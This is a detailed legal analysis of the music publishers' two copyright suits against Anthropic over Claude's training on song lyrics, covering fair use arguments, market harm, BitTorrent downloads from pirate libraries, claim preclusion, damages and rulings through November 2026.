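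The remaining dispute was over the use of lyrics in training. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Anthropic argued it would be complicated to keep current and future lyrics out of its data because they appear all over the internet. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade group, supported the publishers. It and others replied that pirate services had also told courts to choose between innovation and copyright, and that those services had lost.

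Lee refused the injunction on March 25, 2025, finding the request too broad and irreparable harm unproven. To get an injunction, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that it is likely to suffer harm that a later award of money could not repair. The publishers had argued that unpaid training was shrinking the market for their licenses. Lee answered that they were asking her to define a market for training licenses while "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (quoted in Brittain, 2025).

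She also found that money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3b lyrics suit*. The publishers' argument was awkward here because stronger evidence that AI companies pay for lyrics also makes it easier to calculate what Anthropic should have paid.

In *Anthropic wins early round in music AI copyright case*, Brittain quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who welcomed the defeat of a "disruptive and amorphous request". The win mattered because Anthropic could keep training on lyrics while the case continued, but Lee did not decide whether that training was fair use.

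### Three claims dismissed, revived and partly dropped

Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claims for contributory infringement, vicarious infringement and removal of copyright management information (CMI), but not the claim for direct infringement. Lee dismissed all three on March 26, 2025, the day after the injunction ruling, with leave to amend. Contributory and vicarious infringement both require someone other than Anthropic to have infringed. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, which Lee found insufficient, according to Loeb & Loeb.

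The publishers rewrote the complaint, and on October 6, 2025 Lee let all three claims continue in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). For contributory infringement, the publishers had to allege that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by users. They met this requirement by alleging that Anthropic built its first guardrails after catching Claude returning lyrics, learned of each prompt that triggered a guardrail, and studied cases in which users got past them. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", but at that stage Lee had to assume they were true.

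Anthropic's only argument against the vicarious infringement claim was that it had no direct financial interest in users copying lyrics. Lee rejected that argument for the second time. The publishers had alleged that customers who connect their own software to Claude pay both when they request a lyric and when they receive the answer.

The CMI claim rests on Anthropic's choice of extraction tool, which the Presley owners also describe. According to the publishers, when Anthropic's cofounders tested two tools on a web page with footnotes, an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, jusText kept all three and Newspaper removed them, which someone called "a significant improvement". The jusText result is odd, given how the tool's published code treats the © symbol. The publishers also alleged that some cofounders knew language models memorize "A LOT" of their training data. Lee combined the two allegations,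 reasoning that if Anthropic expected Claude to repeat some of its training text and removed the credits first, it had reason to know that the missing credits would hide the copying.

She found support in a March 2025 ruling in Kadrey that had let a similar claim continue. Chhabria dismissed that claim three months later, after finding that Meta's copying was fair use, so the ruling may not help the publishers for long. Anthropic now wants judgment on the CMI claim, arguing that after almost two years of discovery the publishers have not "identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI" (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use*, 2026).

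In October 2025, Lee refused to let the publishers add claims about shadow libraries because they had not investigated the matter diligently enough, according to Miller (2025) in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*.

On April 20, 2026, the publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), which permanently drops the contributory and vicarious claims they had just won back. The day before, they had asked Anthropic to agree to the dismissal, and it had declined. Anthropic still asked Lee for judgment on both claims.

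The publishers gave no reason in the notice for dropping the contributory and vicarious claims. The Supreme Court had decided Cox less than four weeks earlier, and under Cox it no longer matters much that Anthropic knew what users were doing. That explains why the publishers dropped the contributory claim, but not the vicarious one, because Cox did not change the law on vicarious liability. Another problem with both claims is that they treat the user as the person who copies the lyric, which is Anthropic's defense to the direct claim. Without them, the publishers can argue without qualification that Anthropic does the copying.

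### What the training was for

The publishers moved for partial summary judgment on March 23, 2026. They asked Lee to rule that Anthropic directly infringed all 499 lyrics, both in training and in Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use. Anthropic filed its own motion on April 20, seeking the opposite result. It does not deny training on the lyrics, so the dispute over training is almost entirely about fair use.

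Both sides start from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court's most recent major decision on the first fair use factor. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made a series of silkscreens from the photograph. Decades later, his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for an issue about Prince. The Court decided the first factor for Goldsmith because she also licensed her photographs to magazines for stories about Prince, even though Warhol had clearly added something to the photograph. It considered the purpose of the particular use and weighed that against how commercial the use was.

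In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Claude uses lyrics for the same purpose as lyrics websites do. Those sites license lyrics from the publishers and supply them to people who look up the words to a song. The publishers say Anthropic's internal records prove that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer the same requests.

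The publishers extend the argument to new lyrics that Claude writes. An advertiser who needs a jingle can ask Claude for one instead of paying a songwriter whose work Claude was trained on. The jingle may not copy anyone's lyrics, but it still takes the place of lyrics a human songwriter would have written.

The publishers argue that Claude's other uses cannot make the copying of songs transformative. They say Lee should consider only what Anthropic did with their lyrics, and that they find no evidence that training on songs helped Claude write computer code, solve equations or interpret radiology images.

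Anthropic describes the training much more broadly. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that the company's systems collected the lyrics with the rest of the text on the web, and that it trained Claude on them along with billions of other copyrighted works. PYMNTS quotes Anthropic as saying the purpose was to "help Claude understand human language". Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026) reports that the company also compares Claude's learning to the way people absorb the themes of what they read.

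The two book rulings help Anthropic a good deal. Both judges found training highly transformative, and Anthropic quotes one who expected it to be "among the most transformative" uses that many people will see in their lifetimes, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The publishers reply that both judges considered training on text in general and gave too little weight to the commercial purpose that courts must consider under *Warhol*. Neither case involved a model that reproduced the plaintiffs' work in its output. The publishers prefer *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), in which a Delaware judge ruled against a company that had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build a competing research tool. However, Ross's tool was not generative, and its only function was to do what the publisher's product did, whereas writing song lyrics is a minor use of Claude.

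In its September reply, Anthropic argues that the publishers wrongly treat training and Claude's answers as a single use, when *Warhol* requires a court to judge each use separately. It also says that training can hardly have been meant to reproduce lyrics, since anyone can read them free online and Claude has guardrails against reciting them. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) summarizes both arguments.

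The point about free lyrics is weaker because many sites that are free to readers pay the publishers, while Anthropic would be offering the same text through Claude without paying. The point about guardrails depends on when Anthropic introduced them. The publishers say it added them only after the suit, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them. The publishers' own amended complaint describes limited guardrails from before the suit, so the two sides probably disagree mainly about how much the early ones blocked.

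Separating the two uses would protect training even if Lee finds that some of Claude's answers infringe. It might not save Anthropic much money in this case, because one infringing answer for each song would support an award for all 499. But Anthropic would keep the right to train its next model on lyrics without buying a license, which is worth far more to it than $75 million.

### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

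Anthropic said in its April motion that it had not been looking for lyrics. The publishers centered their August 17 reply on this statement, arguing that if Anthropic had no particular need for their songs, it had no justification for copying them. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) traces the argument to *Warhol*, where the Court wanted a reason for borrowing from that particular photograph. A parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" has to borrow from the song so that listeners know what it is making fun of, whereas a company teaching a machine English can use other English text.

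Anthropic answered on September 8 that it needed essentially all the text publicly available on the internet to train a general-purpose model, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it had collected.

Each answer has a weakness. By calling lyrics a tiny fraction, Anthropic makes them look dispensable, and a judge might ask why it did not filter them out. But the publishers' test would be very hard for any project of this size to pass. No single work in a collection of billions is necessary, so every owner could make the same complaint until nothing was left. Google faced a similar difficulty when it scanned millions of books to make them searchable, and the Second Circuit held in 2015 that the scanning was fair use. Google at least had a reason to scan each book, since a reader can't search a book that isn't in the index, whereas it is harder to say what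 "Roar" in particular did for Claude.

Alsup rejected a version of this argument in Bartz, because copying need only be reasonably necessary. Lee can follow him or decide that lyrics are separate enough from other web text that copying them needs its own justification.

The publishers' claim that their lyrics contributed nothing to Claude's other abilities may also conflict with their claim that those lyrics made Claude good enough at songwriting to threaten human writers. Both could be true if a model learns songwriting mainly from songs. But Claude was also trained on poems, nursery rhymes, hymns and many songs that other companies own. To connect its songwriting to these 499 lyrics, the publishers would ideally compare Claude with a similar model trained without them. Chhabria proposed the same kind of comparison for books.

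### Who makes the copy

The publishers' strongest evidence concerns Claude's answers. They say that in their tests, Claude returned exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs when asked directly, and also returned lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor hired by the publishers, compared the answers with the original lyrics and found that they matched almost word for word. The Presley complaint contains no comparable evidence, and the plaintiffs in Kadrey had none either.

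Anthropic would struggle to defend such answers as fair use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law, and the publishers quote him repeatedly. Anthropic's main argument is that it did not make these copies. It says that the person who types the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents typed many of the prompts.

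Under this argument, if the user makes the copy and was working for the publisher, nobody infringed, because an owner can copy its own lyric. The publishers could then rely only on answers given to ordinary users, and they have given up the contributory and vicarious claims that could have made Anthropic liable for those users' infringement.

The publishers reply that courts have long accepted evidence from investigators. In a 2015 case about unlicensed music, a federal court in Los Angeles relied on performances by the music owners' own agents at the defendants' businesses. The publishers also say that Anthropic acts with volition, the legal term for conduct that directly causes the copying, because it chose the training data, stored it and built the system that sends out the text. Under Anthropic's theory, they argue, a user who asks for a song about Buddy Holly would be the infringer,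 even though that user did not choose to copy "American Pie".

In support, they cite *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit said volition could include controlling a copy or selecting the material to be copied. The same decision largely protected Zillow, a property website, from liability for house photographs that its system had published automatically from outside feeds. Neither part of the decision clearly applies to Claude. Anthropic chose to train on a vast amount of text, though it says it never chose the songs. But the lyrics users see come from Anthropic's model, and nobody else uploaded them.

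The publishers also cite the guardrails in their August reply. They argue that if Anthropic can stop Claude from reciting a lyric, it controls what Claude recites. In 2025 they had cited the same guardrails as evidence that Anthropic knew about infringement. Anthropic cites them as proof that it never wanted Claude to recite lyrics. Lee may be reluctant to treat filters mainly as evidence against the company that installed them, because such a ruling would give AI developers a reason to install fewer.

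### Market harm

The publishers allege three kinds of harm under the fourth fair use factor. They also argue that they don't have to prove lost sales, only that the potential market would likely be harmed if many companies did what Anthropic did.

The publishers license lyrics to Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, and to the distributors LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply Google and others. If Claude supplies the same lyrics without a license, its users have less reason to visit the companies that pay, which is the first kind of harm. The publishers also sell rights for sheet music, karaoke, samples and greeting cards, and they say Claude's altered versions of their songs compete with those licensed uses. In one filing, Anthropic cites expert analysis that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics and calls its current guardrails "extremely effective". That evidence helps Anthropic,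 but it concerns a chatbot with guardrails, and a court asking what would happen if everyone did what Anthropic did might consider a chatbot without them.

The second is market dilution, the theory that Chhabria thought would often decide these cases. The publishers have given it much more attention than the authors in Kadrey did. They wrote that "this market harm is not hypothetical", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution say music publishers*.

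Streaming makes dilution easier to explain for songs than for books. Spotify and similar services put money into a royalty pool and divide it according to each song's share of plays. Suppose the pool for a month is $1,000 and one publisher's songs get 100 of the 10,000 plays. The publisher gets $10. If listeners add 1,000 plays of AI-written songs, the same 100 plays bring in $9.09, about 9% less.

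A thousand extra plays of new human songs would have the same effect, and nobody would call that infringement. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet and Edward Lee of Santa Clara University make a related objection in a brief supporting Anthropic, saying the publishers want to "radically expand their copyrights" to cover whole genres, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees with them. The publishers reply, borrowing from Chhabria and the Copyright Office, that scale matters. Claude can write fifty songs in a few minutes, which might take a rival songwriter a year, partly because it learned from the songs it now competes with.

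The other difficulty is tracing the harm to Claude. Claude writes lyrics, but another program or a human musician usually has to supply the tune and recording before a song can reach Spotify. The publishers would have to show that a meaningful number of AI songs on streaming services have lyrics by Claude, that those lyrics drew plays or income away from human songs, and that training on the publishers' lyrics contributed to that loss. They cite AI songs on the charts and interviews that Anthropic collected through Claude, in which creative workers worried that AI music would saturate streaming platforms. This evidence shows that the worry is widespread, but not how much Claude contributes to the AI music on those platforms.

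Anthropic has a good piece of evidence on this point. In March 2026, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue." A public company has strong reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. That same month, Universal's publishing companies told Lee about saturated streaming platforms. The two statements can be reconciled, since an amount too small to matter to Universal could still matter to a songwriter, and future harm also counts under the law.

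The third kind of harm is the loss of fees for training licenses. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees, so the publishers need Lee to disagree with two colleagues. They have better facts than the authors in those cases. They say copyright owners have signed hundreds of licensing deals with AI developers, and they themselves have licensed songs for training to Udio and Klay Vision, two AI music companies. Some older case law supports counting fees where a working market exists. In 1994 the Second Circuit counted them when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles, because Texaco could have bought licenses through a central clearinghouse.

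Anthropic says the publishers cannot claim a market in training licenses, and Chhabria's objection that counting the license fees is circular applies to songs as well as books. The deals with Udio and Klay are weak evidence of what a general chatbot company would pay for lyrics that it says it never looked for, because Udio and Klay make music and have obvious reasons to want Universal's cooperation.

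The Authors Guild, book publishers and news organizations filed a brief supporting the music publishers, arguing that unlicensed training interferes with the deals that copyright owners are now signing, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). Two briefs from the technology industry support Anthropic. *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists all the briefs. The blog's author discloses that he took part in one of those for Anthropic.

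### The October 2026 hearings

By the time Lee heard the motions, the parties were arguing over several kinds of text that Claude produces, each with its own legal problem.

| What Claude returns | The publishers' argument | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| An existing lyric | It is an infringing copy that replaces licensed sources | The user causes the copy, and guardrails now block such requests |
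| A mash-up or altered version | It is an unlicensed adaptation | The user causes it |
| A new lyric | It dilutes the market for human songs | Training leads to new content, and the publishers have shown no specific harm |
| Code, research and other text | It has nothing to do with their lyrics | It shows what the training was for |

At the all-day hearing on October 21, Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That is about 650 a day, which shows that people use Claude to write songs. But the total counts a birthday verse the same as a track meant for Spotify, and it does not show how many of the results anyone released. Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim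 that demand for their own songs was under threat. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, said they had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other language model.

Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defense that day. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she said "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the case. The publishers had compared such lyrics to commercial remixes, which normally need a license. If Lee finds mash-ups fair, the publishers would still have their claim over exact copies, which Anthropic says its guardrails now prevent, and their dilution theory about new lyrics, the hardest part of the case to prove.

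The parties returned on October 30, a date set for the remaining motions about expert witnesses. This time Lee was frustrated with Anthropic. She called its fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Her frustration is understandable given the briefs. Anthropic points to Claude's work in science and business to show that training is transformative, but when the publishers point to the lyrics Claude produces, it says that outputs are a separate use. In a respectable version of this position, a court would look at the general purpose of training and then judge each infringing answer separately. Anthropic would still have to say which outputs count toward that purpose.

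Neither set of remarks binds Lee. She could find that training is fair use and still hold Anthropic liable for the lyrics Claude reproduced, which would give each side something to appeal. She could also leave market harm to a jury, since the experts disagree about the facts. Lee had issued no reported ruling on the motions by early November 2026.

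## The January 2026 piracy suit by the same publishers

While the motions in Concord I were pending, Lee's court ruled on part of Concord II, the second suit that Concord, Universal and ABKCO brought against Anthropic. They filed it on January 28, 2026, as No. 5:26-cv-00880. It covers 20,517 works, compared with 499 in the first suit, and seeks more than $3 billion, compared with about $75 million. It also names two of Anthropic's founders as defendants and accuses Anthropic of torrenting pirated songbooks, an accusation Lee had not let the publishers make in the first case.

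### The refused amendment

The publishers had been suing Anthropic for almost two years before they accused it of torrenting. They said they learned about the torrenting from a July 2025 order in Bartz, in which Alsup let the authors sue as a class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). The order discussed Anthropic's use of BitTorrent to get books from LibGen, where the publishers said they had found more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music.

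On August 11, 2025, the publishers asked Lee for permission to amend their complaint. They wanted to add the downloads to their existing infringement claims and bring new claims over uploading, as PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026) explains. They also wanted to add the songs in the torrented books to their list of works, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025).

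The publishers did get some of the evidence. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge van Keulen, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered Anthropic to give them the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers could then search those files for their own songs instead of guessing which books Anthropic had. Van Keulen postponed their wider request for all documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent until Lee decided whether torrenting belonged in the case.

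Anthropic called the proposed claims "Bartz II" and objected that the publishers were trying to "fundamentally transform this case at the eleventh hour". The deadline for gathering facts, which the court had already extended twice, was October 21. A plaintiff who wants to add claims this late must show good cause, which in the Ninth Circuit depends mainly on the plaintiff's diligence.

Lee refused the amendment at a hearing on October 8. "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," she said, as MLex reported. She gave her reasons aloud and issued only a brief written order.

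The publishers' excuse is their allegation, reported in IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (2026), that Anthropic concealed the torrenting during discovery in the first suit. If that's true, Lee's ruling was harsh, because a plaintiff can't easily investigate what the defendant is hiding. But the Bartz plaintiffs had publicly accused Anthropic of training on pirated books in August 2024, a year before the publishers asked to amend. That could have prompted the publishers to ask Anthropic where all its books came from.

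The publishers had warned in September that if Lee refused, they would "file their new claims in a separate action" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim*, 2025). They did so less than four months after she refused.

### Whether the refusal should bar the second suit

Claim preclusion is one way courts keep a plaintiff from getting around a refused amendment by filing a new suit. Once a case ends in a final judgment on the merits, the plaintiff cannot sue the same defendant again over the same events. The bar covers every theory the plaintiff could have raised in the first case, even one it never mentioned.

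Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* argued soon after the October hearing that the publishers would very likely face claim preclusion if Concord I reached judgment. Their complaint in that case already contained general allegations about how Anthropic had acquired its training text, so torrenting looks like part of the same dispute. The blog's author later took part in a brief supporting Anthropic, but good precedent supports the argument. In *Adams v. California Department of Health Services* (2007), a plaintiff filed a second suit after a judge refused her late amendment to the first, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its dismissal as a duplicate.

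The publishers have several possible answers. Concord I has no final judgment yet. The torrenting claim covers 714 works, so at least 215 of them were not among the 499 in the first suit. Preclusion generally doesn't cover conduct after the first suit began, which should protect the claims about newer versions of Claude. The torrenting claim is more vulnerable to preclusion because Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, before the publishers first sued.

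The publishers' best argument against preclusion on the torrenting is that Anthropic concealed it. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff can avoid preclusion if it left out a claim because the defendant hid the facts. But the publishers knew the facts by the summer of 2025, while Concord I was still pending, and Lee blamed the delay on their own lack of diligence. They would have to persuade her, or an appeals court, that Anthropic was more to blame.

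Both sides have also changed their position on how closely the cases are related. When the publishers sought to amend their complaint in Concord I, they argued that separate suits would split "closely related factual and legal claims". In the new case, they call the infringements "distinct and separate" from those in the first (*Exhibit C Redline of First Amended Complaint against Complaint*, 2026). Anthropic had said the torrenting claims would transform Concord I. In March 2026, it told Lee that Concord II asserts the "same infringement theories already being litigated", with a piracy claim added, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026).

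Anthropic made that argument in a request to pause Concord II indefinitely. It had earlier supported sending the case to Lee, while the publishers took no firm position, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic debate whether court should relate 2d lawsuit* (2026).

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Lee denied the indefinite pause on April 24, 2026, but delayed all the related cases by about 90 days. She wrote that the second suit, the "BitTorrent Case", contains claims and legal theories absent from the first, and that discovery on them should go ahead whatever happens in Concord I. She probably did not consider the torrenting claim an improper second attempt, since she ordered the parties to start gathering evidence for it. But this was a scheduling decision, and preclusion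 can bar new theories if they arise from the same events.

In August, Anthropic did not ask Lee to dismiss the torrenting claim. It can still raise preclusion as a defense, which would become stronger if Concord I reached final judgment first.

The age of the downloads is less of a problem for the publishers. They sued more than three years after the last download, but under the Ninth Circuit's discovery rule, Anthropic would have to show that the publishers should have known about the torrenting by January 2023. Nothing about it was public then, and Anthropic had not yet released Claude.

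### Songbooks from pirate libraries

The publishers allege that the millions of books Anthropic took from LibGen and PiLiMi included collections of lyrics and sheet music containing their songs. They name "Wild Horses", "Sweet Caroline" and "Eye of the Tiger" among the works at issue.

A pirated songbook is better evidence for the publishers than a lyric on a free web page, because a company that downloads one has clearly avoided paying for it. The publishers can also use the Bartz findings about where the books came from, which leaves them much less to prove about whether the downloads took place. However, Anthropic settled that case and can still contest whether particular songs were in particular files.

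The publishers plead the downloading as a wrong in its own right. Music Business Worldwide's *6 key arguments from Concord and UMG's $3bn Anthropic lawsuit* quotes them calling it "a standalone act of unmistakable, irredeemable infringement". They separate the downloads from the training so that they can still win on the downloads if the court finds that the training was fair use, as the authors did in Bartz. They also allege the same facts that mattered most to Alsup, that Anthropic put the books in a "general-purpose central library" and planned to keep them forever.

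Anthropic's best reply is Chhabria's ruling for Meta, which judged downloads from a shadow library by their final purpose. Meta had trained Llama on the books it downloaded, whereas Anthropic, according to PPC Land, has denied using any of the torrented books to train its commercial Claude models. The denial helps Anthropic against a claim that Claude learned lyrics from pirated songbooks, but it makes the downloads harder to defend as fair use, because Anthropic would have to justify them by some other training or by a plan to train that it never carried out.

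### Why uploading matters

BitTorrent users normally upload pieces of a file while they download the rest, so the publishers allege that Anthropic distributed their songs while downloading them. That would infringe their distribution right as well as their reproduction right.

Uploading the books is harder to defend as fair use than downloading them. A company can say it needed a book to train a model, but sending that book to strangers did not help train Claude. Uploading also harms the market, since someone who gets a free songbook has less reason to buy one. Anthropic could argue that uploading is part of how BitTorrent works and that it never meant to distribute anything. But direct infringement doesn't require intent, and Anthropic chose to use BitTorrent.

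The publishers still have to prove that the uploads happened. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) that distribution requires actually disseminating a copy, so making a file available isn't enough. Users can set their software to limit or block uploads, and a user who shares a large collection may upload pieces of some books and none of others. Without logs from 2021 and 2022, the publishers may struggle to connect an upload to any particular song.

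The complaint alleges that each torrented work "was likely shared thousands if not tens of thousands of times", which is also hard to believe if it refers to Anthropic alone. Anthropic took about five million books from LibGen, so sharing each one just a thousand times would have meant uploading five billion copies. The publishers also allege that Anthropic contributed to further infringement, so they may be counting copies that other users passed on afterwards. In that case, Anthropic's own share could be tiny.

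### Where the $3 billion comes from

Almost all of the $3 billion comes from the claims about training and Claude's answers, though news coverage often connects the figure to piracy. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) gives the two lists of works separately. The totals below are the number of works on each list multiplied by the statutory limits.

| Claim | Works | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
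|---|---|---|---|
| Torrenting | 714 | $535,500 | $107.1 million |
| Training and Claude's answers | 20,517 | $15.4 million | $3.08 billion |

A song on both lists would still bring only one award. So if Lee or an appeals court finds that training is fair use, most of the $3 billion would depend on the claims about Claude's answers. If the publishers lose those claims too, the torrenting claim could bring at most $107.1 million.

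The maximum damages for torrenting could shrink further. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when a court sets statutory damages, so Anthropic could argue that a book of a hundred songs should produce one award instead of a hundred. The publishers have a good counterargument, because the Ninth Circuit considers whether each part has independent economic value, and the publishers license songs individually.

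The top rate also requires willful infringement, and the publishers have stronger allegations of willfulness for the torrenting than for the training. They allege that Amodei called LibGen "sketchy" and that Anthropic's Archive Team deemed it a "blatant violation of copyright", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over 'brazen' copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs* (2026). Nobody has reported anything as blunt about lyrics scraped from public websites, so the evidence that could justify the highest awards concerns the smaller list of songs.

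A trial over 20,517 songs would be hard to hold because each song has its own ownership history. In her April order, Lee asked the parties to consider litigating a set of representative works first. She compared this to a bellwether plan, in which a court tries a few typical claims to help the parties value the others. The publishers would want "Sweet Caroline" in that set, and Anthropic would presumably look for songs with doubtful ownership and few copies online.

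### The claims against Amodei and Mann

The publishers name Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Benjamin Mann, another cofounder, as individual defendants. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell did the same in August (Fortune, 2026).

Music Business Worldwide describes this as an attempt to pierce the corporate veil, which means getting a court to make owners pay a company's debts. The publishers don't need to do that, because anyone who personally infringes a copyright is liable for it, even if their employer told them to do it.

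The case against Mann is simple. The complaint alleges that in June 2021 he "personally used BitTorrent" to download about five million books from LibGen, which matches the account of the downloads in Bartz. If those books included pirated songbooks and fair use does not excuse the copying, he is a direct infringer.

The publishers allege that Amodei discussed and authorized the torrenting, not that he downloaded anything himself. They also allege that he and Mann led an earlier effort to torrent pirated books at OpenAI, where both worked before founding Anthropic. If true, this would suggest that they knew what they were doing in 2021, but it concerns another company's copying and would not by itself prove the claim against Anthropic.

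Naming the founders puts more pressure on Anthropic to settle. A finding that its chief executive personally took part in piracy would be embarrassing whatever the damages, and the company may be reluctant to have either man questioned in front of a jury. Naming them doesn't increase the damages, because people who infringe the same work together jointly owe one statutory award.

### The August motions to dismiss

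The original complaint also accused Anthropic of vicarious infringement. In her April order, Lee noted that this claim repeated almost word for word one the publishers were trying to drop from Concord I, and she told the parties to discuss dropping it here too. The publishers withdrew the claim and filed an amended complaint, according to AI Musicpreneur.

On August 3, 2026, Anthropic and Amodei each filed a motion against parts of the new complaint. Anthropic challenged the claim over Claude's answers and the claim over copyright management information (CMI). Amodei challenged only the claim that he had directly infringed by torrenting. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) summarizes both motions.

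Anthropic argued that the publishers had sued over 20,517 works without giving "even a single example" of an answer from Claude that reproduced one. It asked Lee to dismiss the claim about Claude's answers permanently, because the publishers had been suing it for years and had already amended their complaint.

The omission is awkward for the publishers because they allege that Anthropic's guardrails covered only a limited number of songs, including the ones in Concord I. If so, anyone should be able to get the lyrics to the many other songs by asking Claude for them. The publishers could answer that a complaint only has to make infringement plausible, and that Claude returned all 499 lyrics in their tests for the first suit. That argument is reasonable for older versions of Claude but weaker for versions released after Anthropic strengthened the guardrails.

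On CMI, Anthropic argued that the law forbids removing credits only from a complete work. The works here are musical compositions, which contain both music and words, and Anthropic said the publishers never alleged that it had the complete compositions. But a lyrics page can infringe the copyright in a song even if it contains no music, so it would be odd if the credits on that page had no protection. The publishers also allege that Anthropic torrented sheet music, which normally includes both the notes and the words. Their CMI claim centers on text that Anthropic extracted for training, though, so the sheet music helps that claim only if Anthropic put it through the same process.

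In September, the Ninth Circuit gave Anthropic some help when it upheld the dismissal of CMI claims over an AI model that writes computer code, in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic told Lee about the decision the next day in Concord I, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Lee had let the publishers' CMI claim in Concord I continue a year earlier, but she must follow the Ninth Circuit's decision wherever it applies.

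Amodei's lawyers argued that the complaint "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself" and that its allegations amount to contributory infringement. The publishers answered on August 31 that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorizes or directs the copying, and that Amodei directed employees to torrent from LibGen and PiLiMi.

Ninth Circuit precedent supports both positions. The court has held corporate officers personally liable for wrongs they authorize or direct. But the Copyright Act's mention of a right to "authorize" copying doesn't settle the matter for the publishers, because the court read that word in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994) as referring to contributory liability.

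Even if Amodei won this argument, he would still face the contributory claim, which his motion left in place. Cox would not help him much against it, because telling an employee to download pirated books would clearly be inducing infringement. The main difference is that, on that claim, the publishers would have to prove his intent.

In their August 31 filings, the publishers called the defendants' challenges "thin" and said they ignored "extensive" allegations, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

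### The November 4 ruling

The hearing on both motions was set for November 4. Law360 reported that the judge that day dismissed claims that Anthropic and Amodei had copied lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but gave the publishers leave to amend. Law360's summary does not identify the dismissed counts or the judge's reasons, and readers could easily think the whole case had failed.

The motions were much narrower than that.

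| Claim in Concord II | What the August motions asked for |
|---|---|
| Torrenting by Anthropic | Nothing |
| Torrenting by Mann | Nothing |
| Direct infringement by Amodei through torrenting | Dismissal, because he copied nothing himself |
| Contributory infringement by Amodei | Nothing |
| Training copies | Nothing |
| Claude's answers | Dismissal, for lack of any example |
| Removal of CMI | Dismissal, because Anthropic had no complete compositions |

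Judges rarely dismiss claims that nobody has challenged, so the court probably granted all or part of both motions, and the claims over torrenting and training copies probably continue against Anthropic. Law360 mentions Anthropic and Amodei but not Mann, which is consistent with this, since neither motion challenged the claim against him.

If so, the ruling was a limited win for Anthropic. It would not reduce the $3 billion maximum, because the training claim covers the same 20,517 songs, but it would remove the publishers' other means of seeking that money if training turns out to be fair use. The torrenting claim, which was the reason for filing a second suit, would be unaffected.

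Leave to amend matters most for the claim over Claude's answers, which Anthropic had wanted dismissed permanently. If the problem was the missing example, the publishers can fix it by getting Claude to return one of their lyrics and attaching the result. The Presley owners have the same reason to start testing Claude, since their complaint reportedly has no copied lyric either. If the CMI claim failed because Anthropic never had complete compositions, adding more facts about lyrics websites would not fix it. The publishers would have to connect the removal of credits to sheet music or persuade an appeals court that a lyric is enough.

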